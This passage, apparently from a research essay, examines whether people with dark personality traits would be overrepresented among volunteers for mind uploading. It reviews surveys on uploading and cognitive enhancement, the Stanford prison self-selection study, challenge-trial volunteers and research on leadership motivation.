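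Fat tails could make a large difference. With a correlation of 0.18 and a fat-tailed Student's t distribution (four degrees of freedom), about 15 percent of the keenest 1 percent would come from the worst 1 percent in character, compared with 3 percent under the bell curve. The best 1 percent would make up nearly 6 percent of these volunteers, instead of 0.2 percent. Because the pool would contain many more very good and very bad people, choosing well among the volunteers would be more valuable.

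The effect would be weaker if the most extreme ambition came from something unrelated to character. Suppose a person's desire for power is the sum of two independent parts, one due to the harmful trait and the other due to everything else. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) implies that if the second part has much fatter tails than the first, the average level of the harmful trait among the most ambitious people returns to the population average. For example, a few people might have an overwhelming conviction that destiny has chosen them to rule, and among the most ambitious they would outnumber those whose ambition comes from callousness. They might be dangerous too, but for a different reason.

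Surveys are unlikely to settle which model is right. In a sample of 1,000 people, the bell curve with r at 0.18 predicts an average of 0.3 people in the top 1 percent on both traits, and the fat-tailed alternative predicts about 1.5, so finding one such person would be compatible with either. Malevergne and Sornette knew of no reliable way to estimate this kind of dependence from data, even in finance, where data are plentiful. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* adds that milder versions of Student's t can be hard to tell from the bell curve at moderate correlations. The figure of 3 percent could therefore be off by a factor of several, even if surveys measured r perfectly.

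### Other reasons for coming forward

People also volunteer for reasons unrelated to power, such as curiosity, money or fear of death. If these reasons are also unrelated to the harmful trait, they weaken the effect. For instance, if the desire for power correlates only 0.5 with the willingness to come forward, the correlation between willingness and the harmful trait drops from 0.18 to 0.09. People in the worst 1 percent then make up 1.8 percent of volunteers. The effect could weaken considerably for uploading, which offers the hope of a longer life as well as power.

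Altruism could even reverse the effect, since altruistic people tend to have less of the dark traits. Suppose that willingness depends equally on the desire for power and on altruism, and that these two motives are unrelated. If altruism has a correlation of -0.18 with the harmful trait, it exactly cancels the effect of the desire for power. If the correlation is -0.40, the result is advantageous selection, with volunteers who are on average about 0.4 standard deviations better than the population and only 0.3 percent of whom come from the worst 1 percent.

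But the cancellation depends on the two motives adding up within each person, so the keenest volunteers usually have plenty of both. If either motive is enough by itself, half of the volunteers may come forward for power and half out of altruism. With correlations of 0.18 and -0.18, the average volunteer is then no worse than the average person, but about 1.6 percent of the pool still comes from the worst 1 percent of people. A survey that reported only averages would therefore understate the risk, because the altruists offset the dangerous people in the average without removing them from the pool.

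Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an extreme case of reversal, in which people select on the sum of two parts, and the second part is occasionally enormous, mostly when the first is small. The more strictly they select for a high sum, the closer the first part gets to its minimum. If callousness made people slightly keener on power, while the least callous occasionally felt an overwhelming duty to serve, the keenest volunteers would have almost no callousness. There is no evidence that people are like this, but in principle a harmful trait can add to everyone's ambition and still be rare among the most ambitious.

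### When others choose among the volunteers

When voters, a board or a laboratory choose among the volunteers, they add a second round of selection. Breeders often select in rounds too. *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory* gives a worked example in which breeders keep about a quarter of the candidates in the first round, then about a fifth of those in the second. The total gain is the sum of the gains from the two rounds.

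Suppose that a board picks the most confident tenth of the volunteers, and that confidence is unrelated to the desire for power but has a correlation of 0.2 with the harmful trait. The people chosen would average 1.76 standard deviations above the volunteer mean in confidence, which would add 0.35 standard deviations on the harmful trait to the volunteers' existing shift of 0.48. About 6 percent of them would come from the worst 1 percent of the population, twice the share among the volunteers. If the board instead chose on a quality with a correlation of -0.2, such as a reputation for treating subordinates well, it would remove most of the original shift, and the share would fall to about 1.2 percent, close to what a lottery across the whole population would give. The board could have either effect without knowing anything about dark traits.

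## Who says they would be uploaded?

Nobody can volunteer to be uploaded yet, so most of the evidence about who would do it comes from questionnaires. In some, people judge a fictional character who uploads himself. In others, they say whether they would use such a technology themselves. The second kind is more relevant to adverse selection, because many people tolerate in others what they would never do.

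### Approving of someone else's upload

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested the worry that uploading would appeal mainly to callous and selfish people. Their final sample was 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in the Short Dark Triad and a questionnaire about disgust, and judged 12 moral dilemmas about harming one person to save several others, for example by pushing a bystander in front of a trolley.

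Participants then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy their workings to a computer. His body falls to the ground, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements about his conduct, such as whether he had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment. The statements did not cover what participants would do in his place.

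Approval of uploading had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.15 with psychopathy and -0.01 with narcissism. It was more strongly correlated with willingness to sacrifice one person to save many (0.26) and with sexual disgust, such as at overhearing strangers having sex (-0.32), with more easily disgusted people approving less. If approving were the same as volunteering, a correlation of 0.18 would make the most Machiavellian 1 percent of people three times as common among the 1 percent keenest to be uploaded as among people in general.

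But a person who agrees that the scientist did nothing wrong may simply be slow to condemn anyone. Sexual disgust had the strongest link with the answers, even though the story is about robots and neurons. This suggests that the statements partly measure how readily people condemn anything strange. Machiavellian people may condemn less in general, and so approve of many odd things they don't want to do themselves. A comparison story, in which the scientist does something equally strange for a different purpose, would have helped to separate a liking for uploading from general tolerance.

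The paper is also confusing about which results Laakasuo and colleagues had predicted. Before collecting data, they publicly registered a prediction that psychopathy would go with approval. They tested it with a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once and adjusts each for the others. The registered model showed a weak link between psychopathy and approval, but that link stopped being significant when they removed a nonsignificant link between disgust at germs and utilitarian judgments. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which had a stronger link with approval and gave a model that fitted the data better. In the body of the paper they call this step exploratory, but in the abstract they attribute the finding to a preregistered model.

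A correlation of 0.18 among 1,007 people is much too large to be a chance result of testing three traits. The exploratory nature of the analysis matters more for the claim that uploading appeals to Machiavellian people and not to psychopathic ones. The two traits overlap heavily in this sample, with a correlation of 0.53, and the difference between their correlations with approval (0.18 and 0.15) could easily be chance. In a model with all three dark traits, only Machiavellianism predicted approval, but that model fitted the data relatively poorly. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people want immediate rewards and would have little interest in a technology that might bring power in the long run. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

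They also dropped two of the nine psychopathy statements from their models because the answers did not fit well with the rest. One was "I avoid dangerous situations", which may be the most relevant of the nine for someone considering a destructive brain scan.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) examined beliefs about death. It also reports on 1,007 people, but its data come from the same collection as the 2021 study, so it isn't a replication. People who thought that consciousness ends with the body gave the scientist an average approval of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less, with a correlation of -0.19, about as strong as the one with Machiavellianism. These analyses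 were exploratory too, but they suggest that some people favor uploading because they expect no other way to survive death, a motive that has nothing to do with power.

Earlier work by the same group found less sign that character matters. Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018) quotes its summary of four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sex condemned uploading more, as did older people, while science fiction fans were more accepting. According to the passages in Sotala's post, the researchers ruled out personality and values as explanations for their results and found no link between approval and broad personality traits. They measured honesty-humility, which is close to the opposite of Machiavellianism, so a strong link with Machiavellianism should have shown up there. They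 could have missed a weak link, because the studies averaged about 240 people, and a study of that size fails to detect a correlation of 0.18 about one time in five.

### Saying yes for oneself

In *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (2023), Grinschgl, Berdnik and other psychologists at the University of Graz in Austria described eight ways of improving the mind to 257 German speakers, most of them young and well educated. One was uploading, which they presented as a future way to become immortal. Participants rated their agreement that they would use each method from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

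Uploading averaged 2.61, well below the midpoint of 3.5, while drugs averaged 3.19 and memory training 4.66. In the Prolific sample, average approval of the scientist was slightly above the midpoint. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people will accept uploading in others more readily than they would try it themselves. Answers also varied more for uploading than for any other method, so some people were enthusiastic despite the low average.

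Grinschgl and colleagues did not analyze these enthusiasts separately. People who accepted uploading also tended to accept drugs, brain stimulation, gene editing and brain implants, so the researchers averaged acceptance of all five into one score. That score had a correlation of 0.14 with Machiavellianism, 0.13 with grandiose narcissism (openly self-important), 0.15 with vulnerable narcissism (touchy and insecure) and 0.02 with psychopathy. The first three correlations were statistically significant, but only just. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a link and no link, slightly favored no link for Machiavellianism and both kinds of narcissism, and favored no link by about 19 to 1 for psychopathy.

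Any effect of these traits on willingness doesn't seem to be specific to uploading. Willingness to do memory training, play brain-training games or practice controlling one's own brain activity also correlated with Machiavellianism (0.13) and grandiose narcissism (0.19), although these activities offer little power over others. The simplest explanation is that self-interested people are slightly keener on anything that promises them an advantage. They might be keener still on an upload that offered real power, but the survey did not include one.

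The Graz study built on an earlier survey of 450 people, mostly students, who rated their own willingness to use five methods, including uploading. All the dark traits were associated with greater overall willingness, and many of the survey's correlations also appeared for single methods. However, dark traits did not improve a prediction that already included age, education, interest in technology and relevant parts of the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. People's values did improve the prediction. Willingness was higher among people who put more weight on self-enhancement, which in this research means personal power and achievement, and lower among those who put more weight on self-transcendence, which includes concern for other people's welfare (Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer, 2026, *Individual differences and motives for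 the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*). The results for values are closer to what adverse selection predicts than the results for dark traits are, but they too concern willingness to use all five methods combined.

The most recent evidence comes from Grinschgl and colleagues (2026), whose data date from 2023. The first of their two studies tested 203 people in a laboratory. They left out uploading because they saw it as continuing the mind after death, not improving it during life. Willingness to use drugs, brain stimulation, gene editing or brain implants correlated at 0.20 with Machiavellianism and 0.18 with grandiose narcissism. The evidence for the link with Machiavellianism was stronger than in 2023, with a Bayes factor of about 11 to 1 in its favor. The correlation with psychopathy was 0.09 and not significant, but the four statements used to measure psychopathy correlated only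 weakly with one another, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022), in *Human enhancement and personality*, gave 199 people six minutes to list the consequences if anyone could upload their brain and become immortal. Independent raters then scored how positive each answer was and whether it concerned individuals or society. Machiavellian people did not list significantly more benefits or focus significantly more on individuals, though one might expect either if they saw uploading as a route to personal power. For brain stimulation, they did mention more consequences for individuals. The test is weak because the instructions asked for both good and bad consequences, and someone who hopes to dominate others has little reason to write that down.

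The table compares the correlations with dark traits in the studies that reported them. Narcissism here means the grandiose kind.

| Study | What people judged | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laakasuo and colleagues (2021) | Whether someone else's upload was right | 0.18 | -0.01 | 0.15 |
| Grinschgl and colleagues (2022) | How good the consequences of uploading would be | 0.01 | -0.05 | 0.04 |
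| Grinschgl and colleagues (2023) | Own use of five methods, including uploading | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Grinschgl and colleagues (2026) | Own use of four methods, without uploading | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Machiavellianism has the most consistent link with saying yes to being uploaded. Other research has linked dark traits to favorable views of cognitive enhancement, including *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement* (Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi, 2020), a survey of 326 American employees. If the correlation between Machiavellianism and volunteering to be uploaded were also between 0.14 and 0.20, the most Machiavellian 1 percent of people would make up roughly 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the keenest volunteers. The evidence of a link with psychopathy is much weaker, which is mildly reassuring because callousness is a more direct sign of danger than a taste for strategy.

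### Do other traits explain the link away?

In both of the Graz studies that measured dark traits and willingness, the dark traits stopped predicting willingness once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as gender, conscientiousness and an interest in science fiction. But the unadjusted correlations are the ones that matter for adverse selection. Adjusting for other traits helps to explain why Machiavellian people say yes more often, but it doesn't change who volunteers. If young men volunteered more than others and were also more Machiavellian, the volunteers would be more Machiavellian than the population, even if Machiavellianism itself didn't make anyone more willing.

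The adjustments could still help whoever chooses among the volunteers. If the whole difference came from age and gender, choosing volunteers to match the population's mix of age and gender would remove it. If it came from low conscientiousness, they could test for that or look at people's work records.

Other characteristics predicted willingness better than dark traits did. In 2023, interest in science fiction correlated at 0.27 with willingness to use the five methods that included uploading. By the bell-curve calculation, the keenest 1 percent would be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in interest in science fiction, compared with about 0.4 in Machiavellianism.

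Low conscientiousness may be more worrying. The correlation between conscientiousness and willingness in 2023 was -0.22, which would put the keenest 1 percent about 0.6 standard deviations below average in conscientiousness. This is some support for the argument that the first uploads would be incautious, but later results were weaker. Grinschgl and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of -0.17 in their first study, which was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of traits they had tested. In their second study, 197 people answered 48 questions about conscientiousness alone, and the correlation with willingness to use drugs, brain stimulation or brain implants was only -0.08. Willingness was almost unrelated to deliberation, the tendency to think before acting (-0.03), and to novelty seeking (0.08). So people who say yes to new brain technologies do not seem to be especially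 impulsive or keen on novelty, at least when saying yes involves no danger.

### From a questionnaire to an operating table

People may approve of uploading without wanting it for themselves, want it without signing up, or sign up and then withdraw when the date arrives. Their character could affect each of these steps differently.

The surveys also leave out most of what would make the decision hard. The scientist in the story wakes up inside the computer, so readers know that the procedure worked and that he is still himself. Laakasuo and colleagues chose this version to avoid the problem of two copies of one person. The Graz description also promised immortality. A real volunteer would have no such assurance. The scan would probably destroy the volunteer's brain, and the emulation might then fail to run or run with serious damage.

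These drawbacks could easily weaken the link with Machiavellianism. A calculating person loses nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, but has good reason to avoid a destructive scan. If saying yes in a survey correlated at 0.5 with going through with it, and character had no other effect on the decision, a correlation of 0.14 with Machiavellianism would fall to 0.07. The most Machiavellian 1 percent of people would then make up about 1.6 percent of the keenest volunteers. If calculating people were especially likely to back out, they might even be rarer among the volunteers than in the population.

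The link could also become stronger. A fatal procedure would deter people who are merely curious, leaving the dying and those who badly want an upload's abilities. If the first upload stood to gain enormous influence, a desire for power would affect willingness to volunteer more than it does in a survey about living forever or improving one's memory.

The real volunteers might be older than the people who favor uploading in surveys. Older people judged uploading more harshly in the studies that Sotala summarized, and in 2023 younger people were more willing to use the methods that included it. But the people with the least to lose from a destructive scan are mostly old or seriously ill. If organizers accepted only the dying, the typical volunteer would be quite unlike the typical enthusiast in a survey, and correlations among healthy students would be a poor guide to the volunteer's character.

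The samples are also very different from the likely candidates. Laakasuo and colleagues note that Prolific users are probably more curious and open-minded than the general population, and they recommend repeating the study among transhumanists, who favor using technology to overcome human limits. A third of the participants in the 2023 Graz study were studying psychology. Surveys like these measure differences among ordinary people, most of whom would never volunteer. The first upload might come from a few thousand committed enthusiasts, and the same patterns may not hold among them.

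A better survey would describe a destructive procedure with a realistic chance of failure, then ask people whether they would undergo it themselves. It could tell a random half that the upload would have great influence over society, and the other half that it would live quietly under supervision. If dark traits predicted willingness only when the offer included influence, that would be good evidence that power was the attraction. Respondents would still risk nothing by saying yes, whereas people who have signed up for brain preservation have at least committed money to the idea, and people who volunteer for dangerous work have accepted risks to their lives.

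## What are people like who volunteer for dangerous or unusual undertakings?

People who apply for something unpleasant that they believe is real may be a better guide to who would volunteer for a brain scan than people who answer surveys. Students who apply to live in a mock prison may be attracted by the harsh setting. People who agree to catch a virus for research risk their health for strangers, and people who pay to have their brains preserved hope to outlive their bodies. Each group resembles would-be uploads in one way but differs from them in several others.

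### An advertisement for prison life

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues recruited young men for the Stanford Prison Experiment through a newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life". They paid the men $15 a day to live in a mock prison, and decided at random who would be a guard and who a prisoner. They stopped after six days of a planned two weeks because some guards had become cruel and several prisoners had broken down. The people who answer such an advertisement may not be ordinary. That would weaken the experiment as evidence that a bad situation can make ordinary people cruel, which is how textbooks often cite it.

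Carnahan and McFarland tested this possibility in 2004 in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). They placed almost the same advertisement in student newspapers at three universities in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men $70 a day for one to two weeks. At three other universities they left out the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in questionnaires on seven traits, believing the study would take place. The researchers excluded 48 people who reported a history of mental illness or crime, in themselves or their families, or more than one act of theft, vandalism, shoplifting or fighting since the age of 13. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the unspecified one.

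The table shows their average answers on five-point scales. Social dominance is a preference for some groups to rank above others, and authoritarianism combines obedience to authorities with a readiness to punish people whom the authorities condemn. The last column gives the approximate gap in standard deviations, calculated from the manuscript's test statistics.

| Trait | Prison study | Unspecified study | Gap |
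|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Social dominance | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 | -0.43 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 | -0.44 |

The prison volunteers scored worse on all seven traits, even though the screening had already removed people who admitted to repeated fights or thefts. Most of their averages were still near the middle of the scale. But if Machiavellianism follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.56 standard deviations means that people as Machiavellian as the top 1 percent of ordinary study volunteers would make up about 4 percent of the prison volunteers. That is slightly more than the surveys on enhancement and uploading implied for the keenest respondents.

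The study is too small to give a precise estimate. The true gap in Machiavellianism could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, which means the most Machiavellian 1 percent of people would make up between 1.3 and 9 percent of the pool. The differences in authoritarianism, altruism and empathy were significant only on one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Carnahan and McFarland had predicted the direction of all seven differences, so one-sided tests are defensible, but the evidence on those three traits is weaker than on the other four.

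Possible differences between the universities are another weakness. The researchers randomly assigned each advertisement to a set of three universities, but with only two sets, the students in one could easily have differed from those in the other. The prison advertisement also attracted so few people that the researchers later ran it at two universities where they had already run the other version, and 12 of the 30 prison volunteers came from those two. These 12 did not differ significantly from the other 18, but in groups that small, only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more would be significant.

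The mention of prison seems to have put most people off. The two sets of universities had similar numbers of students, yet the study advertised without mentioning prison drew 61 acceptable applicants within two weeks, while the prison study drew only 18 from its original three universities over a longer period. The prison study's applicants may have been harsher partly because gentler people stayed away, as healthy people drop out of insurance when the premium rises.

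Applicants might also have tried to sound tough because they thought the researchers wanted tough people. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaires as if they were applying, 80 for the prison study and 69 for the unspecified one. The two groups did not differ on any trait. This makes deliberate posing a less likely explanation, although people who only imagine applying have less reason to pretend than people who want the money.

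Personality also did not reliably show which study a person had volunteered for. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly identified 57 of the 61 volunteers for the unspecified study, but only 16 of the 30 for the prison study. The other 14 had profiles more typical of the unspecified study's volunteers, and many had probably applied for the money.

### What the prison study can say about power

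None of the applicants knew whether they would be guards or prisoners, so the advertisement did not promise power. Carnahan and McFarland asked 42 male students how most people picture the two groups, and the students rated both as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating than the average man. People with those traits might therefore feel suited to a prison in either role. This is some evidence that harsh settings attract such people, but only indirect evidence that power does.

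The study also could not show that the volunteers would have behaved cruelly, because it did not place them in a simulated prison. Haney and Zimbardo, two of the original experimenters, rejected the idea that character explained what happened at Stanford. According to *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment* (McGreal, 2013), they argued that the participants had scored in the normal range on personality tests, that guards and prisoners had similar scores, and that the scores did not predict who behaved badly.

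The guards and prisoners were alike because they were assigned at random, so their similarity does not show whether they resembled the young men who never applied. The failure to predict the guards' behavior is also weak evidence that personality did not matter, because there were only 11 guards and they behaved in three quite different ways. McGreal calculates that a researcher would need about 50 guards of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of personality.

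It is harder to tell whether the participants were normal. Carnahan and McFarland point out that they averaged 4.57 on an older authoritarianism questionnaire, compared with 3.78 among the 2,099 people its developers had tested and 4.73 among 110 prisoners at San Quentin. Haney and Zimbardo considered the difference from the 3.78 norm fairly small. That norm was also more than 20 years old by 1971.

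McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the Stanford experiment takes too little account of both self-selection and selection by others. They didn't deny that the mock prison had powerful effects. A group of similar people may also behave worse than any of them would elsewhere. The 2007 article suggested that such people "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse", as quoted in the British Psychological Society's digest. If so, a slightly harsh group of volunteers could do more harm than their average scores suggest, and the same might be true of a colony of uploads recruited by a single offer.

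Carnahan and McFarland found a possible real-world example at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003. The guards' company commander testified that the two men they call the ringleaders had asked to work in that part of the prison, saying they worked in corrections at home. Their request is consistent with an attraction to control over others, but relevant experience is also an ordinary reason to ask for a job.

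The students were applying to spend a week or two in a mock prison for a few hundred dollars, a much smaller undertaking than being uploaded. An offer of lasting power might attract people with dark traits more strongly, but it would also attract people with a serious purpose who would have no interest in a mock prison.

### People willing to be infected

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. The volunteers bear most of the risk, and other people get most of the benefit. In the spring of 2020, when nobody knew how dangerous COVID-19 was to healthy adults, thousands of people told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they were willing to be infected with it.

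*Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* (Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,911 potential volunteers and 999 people from a commercial survey panel meant to reflect the American population. When asked to pick their three main reasons from a list of ten, 96 percent of the volunteers chose helping others and potentially saving lives, 79 percent chose contributing to medicine, and only 4 percent chose payment. The volunteers were richer and better educated than the comparison group, so most probably didn't need the money.

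Their past behavior fits what they said about their motives. About 36 percent had registered as bone marrow donors, compared with 15 percent of the comparison group, and 75 percent had given significant amounts to charity, compared with 50 percent. After adjustments for age, gender, income, education and country, they also scored roughly 0.9 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility, which is close to the opposite of Machiavellianism. If even half of that gap were real, selection would be clearly advantageous, with the least honest 1 percent of the population making up only about 0.3 percent of the volunteers.

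There is good reason to think the gap is overstated, however. Nearly 10 percent of the comparison group claimed to have donated a kidney or part of their liver while alive, which is so rare that almost all of these answers must be false. If people who click at random say yes half the time, about a fifth of the group may have been clicking at random. Random answers pull an average toward the middle of the scale, so they would have made the comparison group look less honest than it was. This error is probably too small to explain the whole gap. If careful respondents averaged one standard deviation above the midpoint, random answers from a fifth of the group would lower its average by about 0.2 standard deviations.

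The personality questionnaire also worked badly in this sample. It has only 24 questions for six traits, and the answers did not group into those traits as they should have. So the volunteers may not have been especially honest, and a safer conclusion is that they described themselves more favorably in general. Marsh and colleagues doubt that the volunteers were simply trying to look good, because they would then also have claimed to be more agreeable and conscientious. But the volunteers did score higher on both traits when the averages were compared directly. Only a model that adjusted each trait for the others did not show this, and that adjustment is questionable when the questionnaire separates the traits so poorly.

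1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials, supplied the volunteers and is listed among the authors' affiliations. This is another reason for caution, although Marsh and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. The reported donations are more persuasive evidence because they concern things people had done before anyone asked about their character, even if the survey could not verify them.

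### Are people who accept danger reckless?

One argument about uploading is that people who would accept a risky scan are likely to be incautious in general. Marsh and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking about several kinds of risk. The would-be challenge volunteers were more willing than the comparison group to take recreational risks and social risks, such as defying convention or authority. They were less willing to gamble, risk their health and safety, or do ethically dubious things. The difference in willingness to do ethically dubious things was among the largest.

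These people were willing to risk an infection for a purpose, but said they avoided many of the risks that reckless people take, so they did not have a general taste for risk. They also scored lower on emotionality, which includes fear and anxiety. Fearlessness can be part of psychopathy, but here it came with signs of unusual concern for others, so a volunteer's calm about a fatal scan would not be much of a warning by itself.

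All of this evidence concerns people who said they were willing to be infected but had not yet been offered the chance. Marsh and colleagues note that only a fraction of the people who register as marrow donors eventually donate. Those who back out may be the more cautious or the less committed, which would have opposite effects on the remaining pool.

Some evidence from people who did take part in a trial is consistent with the survey. *The collective voice of early phase COVID-19 vaccine trial participants* reports on 349 people who joined the COV001 vaccine trial. Between 98 and 99 percent agreed that motives such as helping their community or improving other people's health had influenced them, and most denied that personal benefit had. However, they received an experimental vaccine rather than a deliberate infection, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably.

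People who seem selfless can also volunteer out of self-interest. In *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, a British study of attitudes to challenge trials, some people said that volunteering would be exciting and make a good story. Others thought that catching the virus under medical supervision would be safer than catching it by chance. Being uploaded would make an even better story, and a dying person might also see the scan as the safer option.

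### Paid volunteers and organ donors

Healthy people also volunteer for phase 1 trials, the first tests of a new drug in humans, and money is one of their strongest motives. *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* reports that researchers have repeatedly found these volunteers to be less anxious, less inhibited, more extraverted and more open to experience than the general population. They also score higher on psychoticism, an older term for a mixture of tough-mindedness, hostility and disregard for convention, which does not imply mental illness. This picture is less flattering than that of the COVID volunteers, although both groups agreed to medical research that might harm them.

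The pandemic may also have changed who volunteered for phase 1 trials. In *Why not?*, a survey of 320 people who had joined a register for such trials during the pandemic, altruistic motives averaged 4.34 out of 5 and self-interested ones 1.77. Marsh and colleagues suggest that publicity about COVID-19 reached altruistic people who would not normally hear about medical trials. They warn against extending their findings to challenge trials held outside an epidemic. Earlier studies of challenge trials, several in poorer countries, generally found that payment was the main motive, alongside a wish to help.

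People who give a kidney to a stranger sacrifice more than most trial volunteers, because they undergo surgery and permanently lose an organ. Citing earlier research, Marsh and colleagues say that people who donate kidneys or bone marrow value others' welfare unusually highly relative to their own. Like volunteers for a destructive scan, kidney donors accept a serious and irreversible loss. But they expect to live much as before, and donating gives them no advantage over anyone. Uploading could let a volunteer run as a thousand copies, and that prospect would probably attract different people.

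### What an offer promises and what it costs

No single type of person seems to volunteer for everything. *The role of individual differences and attitude in willingness to participate*, a paper on brain stimulation research, lists studies in which agreeable and conscientious people volunteered more, and another in which none of the Big Five traits mattered. The subject of the research seems to matter more. In studies that Carnahan and McFarland review, sensation seekers were especially likely to volunteer for research that sounded exciting, but not for research that sounded dull. Sympathetic people volunteered for studies about helping people in distress, and people with more sexual experience volunteered for a study of erotica.

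Small changes in how a study is described can change who volunteers. In *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability*, Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024) asked 243 students how appealing they found 16 invented studies. Some descriptions mentioned cash or quick course credit, and others mentioned an interesting question or a good time. Their appeal depended on whether a student was motivated more by rewards or by experiences. In two further experiments, the wording also changed which students turned up. Vaughan-Johnston et al. did not measure dark traits, so their findings support the general mechanism behind the prison study but not its particular result.

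The harder or more dangerous an undertaking is, the more its volunteers will differ from average in the traits that go with wanting what it offers, because only the keenest people will accept the hardship or risk. Suppose that keenness has a correlation of 0.18 with callousness. If only the keenest tenth of the population volunteers, the volunteers will be 0.32 standard deviations more callous than average. If only the keenest one in a thousand volunteers, the difference will be 0.61 standard deviations. With a correlation of -0.18, they would be less callous by the same amounts. A painful or fatal procedure could therefore make the pool of volunteers worse if people come for power and better if they come to help.

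An upload offered as private immortality would mainly attract people who badly want to go on living and believe the copy would be them. People who arrange to have their brains or bodies preserved after death have accepted a similar offer. They pay for a chance of revival, perhaps as uploads, and gain no power over anyone in the meantime. A kind person can want to live as much as a callous one, so there is no strong reason to expect bad character here. The price might select slightly for self-interest, since the money could have gone to family or charity, and it certainly selects for people who can pay. The comparison is limited because preservation begins after legal death and doesn't shorten anyone's life, whereas a healthy person who volunteered for a destructive scan might give up decades.

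If the first scans use brains that are already in storage, the relevant terms will be those people accepted when they signed up. Many may have signed up long before being uploaded looked like a route to power. People who sign up once uploads are clearly about to become powerful could be quite different, even if the contract has not changed.

The prison study is the closest of these comparisons to offering uploading as a way to gain power, and it gives the most reason to worry. It is still weak evidence, because it involved 91 students, modest pay and no explicit promise of authority. Offering uploading as a sacrifice for others would be more like a challenge trial. Volunteers might agree to work under supervision on a problem such as a pandemic, with no right to make copies of themselves and no control over the hardware. The evidence from COVID-19 suggests that such an offer could attract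 people who are better than average, at least in an emergency when the need is obvious.

A real offer would probably combine all three attractions, however the organizers described it. The students in Kentucky and Tennessee knew only what the advertisement told them, so a few words could change who applied. People considering being uploaded would also know what an upload might be able to do. If the organizers described the job as a sacrifice but the upload would have great power, calculating people would notice and apply along with the altruists.

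## Do people with dark traits seek and win leadership?

The students who applied to the mock prison did not know whether they would have authority over anyone. Research on leadership is more relevant to the question of power because it covers people who hold real positions and groups that have to find a leader. Psychologists distinguish wanting to lead from being chosen or accepted as a leader (leader emergence) and from leading well (leader effectiveness). People with dark traits want status and leadership more than others do, but they are only slightly more likely to become leaders, and other people don't generally consider them better leaders.

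### Wanting to lead

*Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a 2025 paper, measured how much people wanted status, meaning respect and admiration. In its first study, this desire correlated at 0.51 with grandiose narcissism, 0.30 with psychopathy and 0.19 with Machiavellianism. By the bell-curve calculation, the most psychopathic 1 percent of people would make up nearly 6 percent of the 1 percent who want status most, and the most Machiavellian 1 percent about 3 percent.

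The same calculation gives 13 percent for narcissism, but this is partly circular because narcissism is defined in part by a need for admiration. The correlation with psychopathy is better evidence. Wanting status is also not quite the same as wanting power, since a surgeon or a violinist can win admiration without commanding anyone. Once the researchers allowed for the desire for status, people with dark traits had no particularly strong wish to be liked or accepted. This may be more worrying, because someone who wants to be looked up to but doesn't mind being disliked has one less reason to treat people well.

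*Narcissism, Identity, and Motivation to Lead* found that narcissistic people in both Britain and China were more eager to lead for its own sake, so the link is not limited to Western countries.

Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, surveyed 750 university students about whether they intended to lead and their reasons for leading. The reasons were enjoying leadership and seeing oneself as a leader, a sense of duty, and an unselfish willingness to lead without calculating the personal gains or losses. The first two reasons helped explain which students intended to lead, but the third did not. This partly contradicts Plato, who thought good people would lead only under pressure, since a sense of duty seems to move some people to lead without it. But an organization that relies on volunteers shouldn't expect selfless people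 to be more common among them than among the people they come from.

Self-doubt may also affect who seeks leadership. Guillén Ramo, Jacquart and Hogg (2023) start from the theory that people who feel unsure of themselves look for a leader to follow, and so become less keen to lead. They predicted that this would affect people with strong dark traits less, because they have a powerful drive to dominate others. If so, the pool of candidates could get worse in unsettled times because other people held back, even if those with strong dark traits became no more ambitious.

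### Narcissists and first impressions

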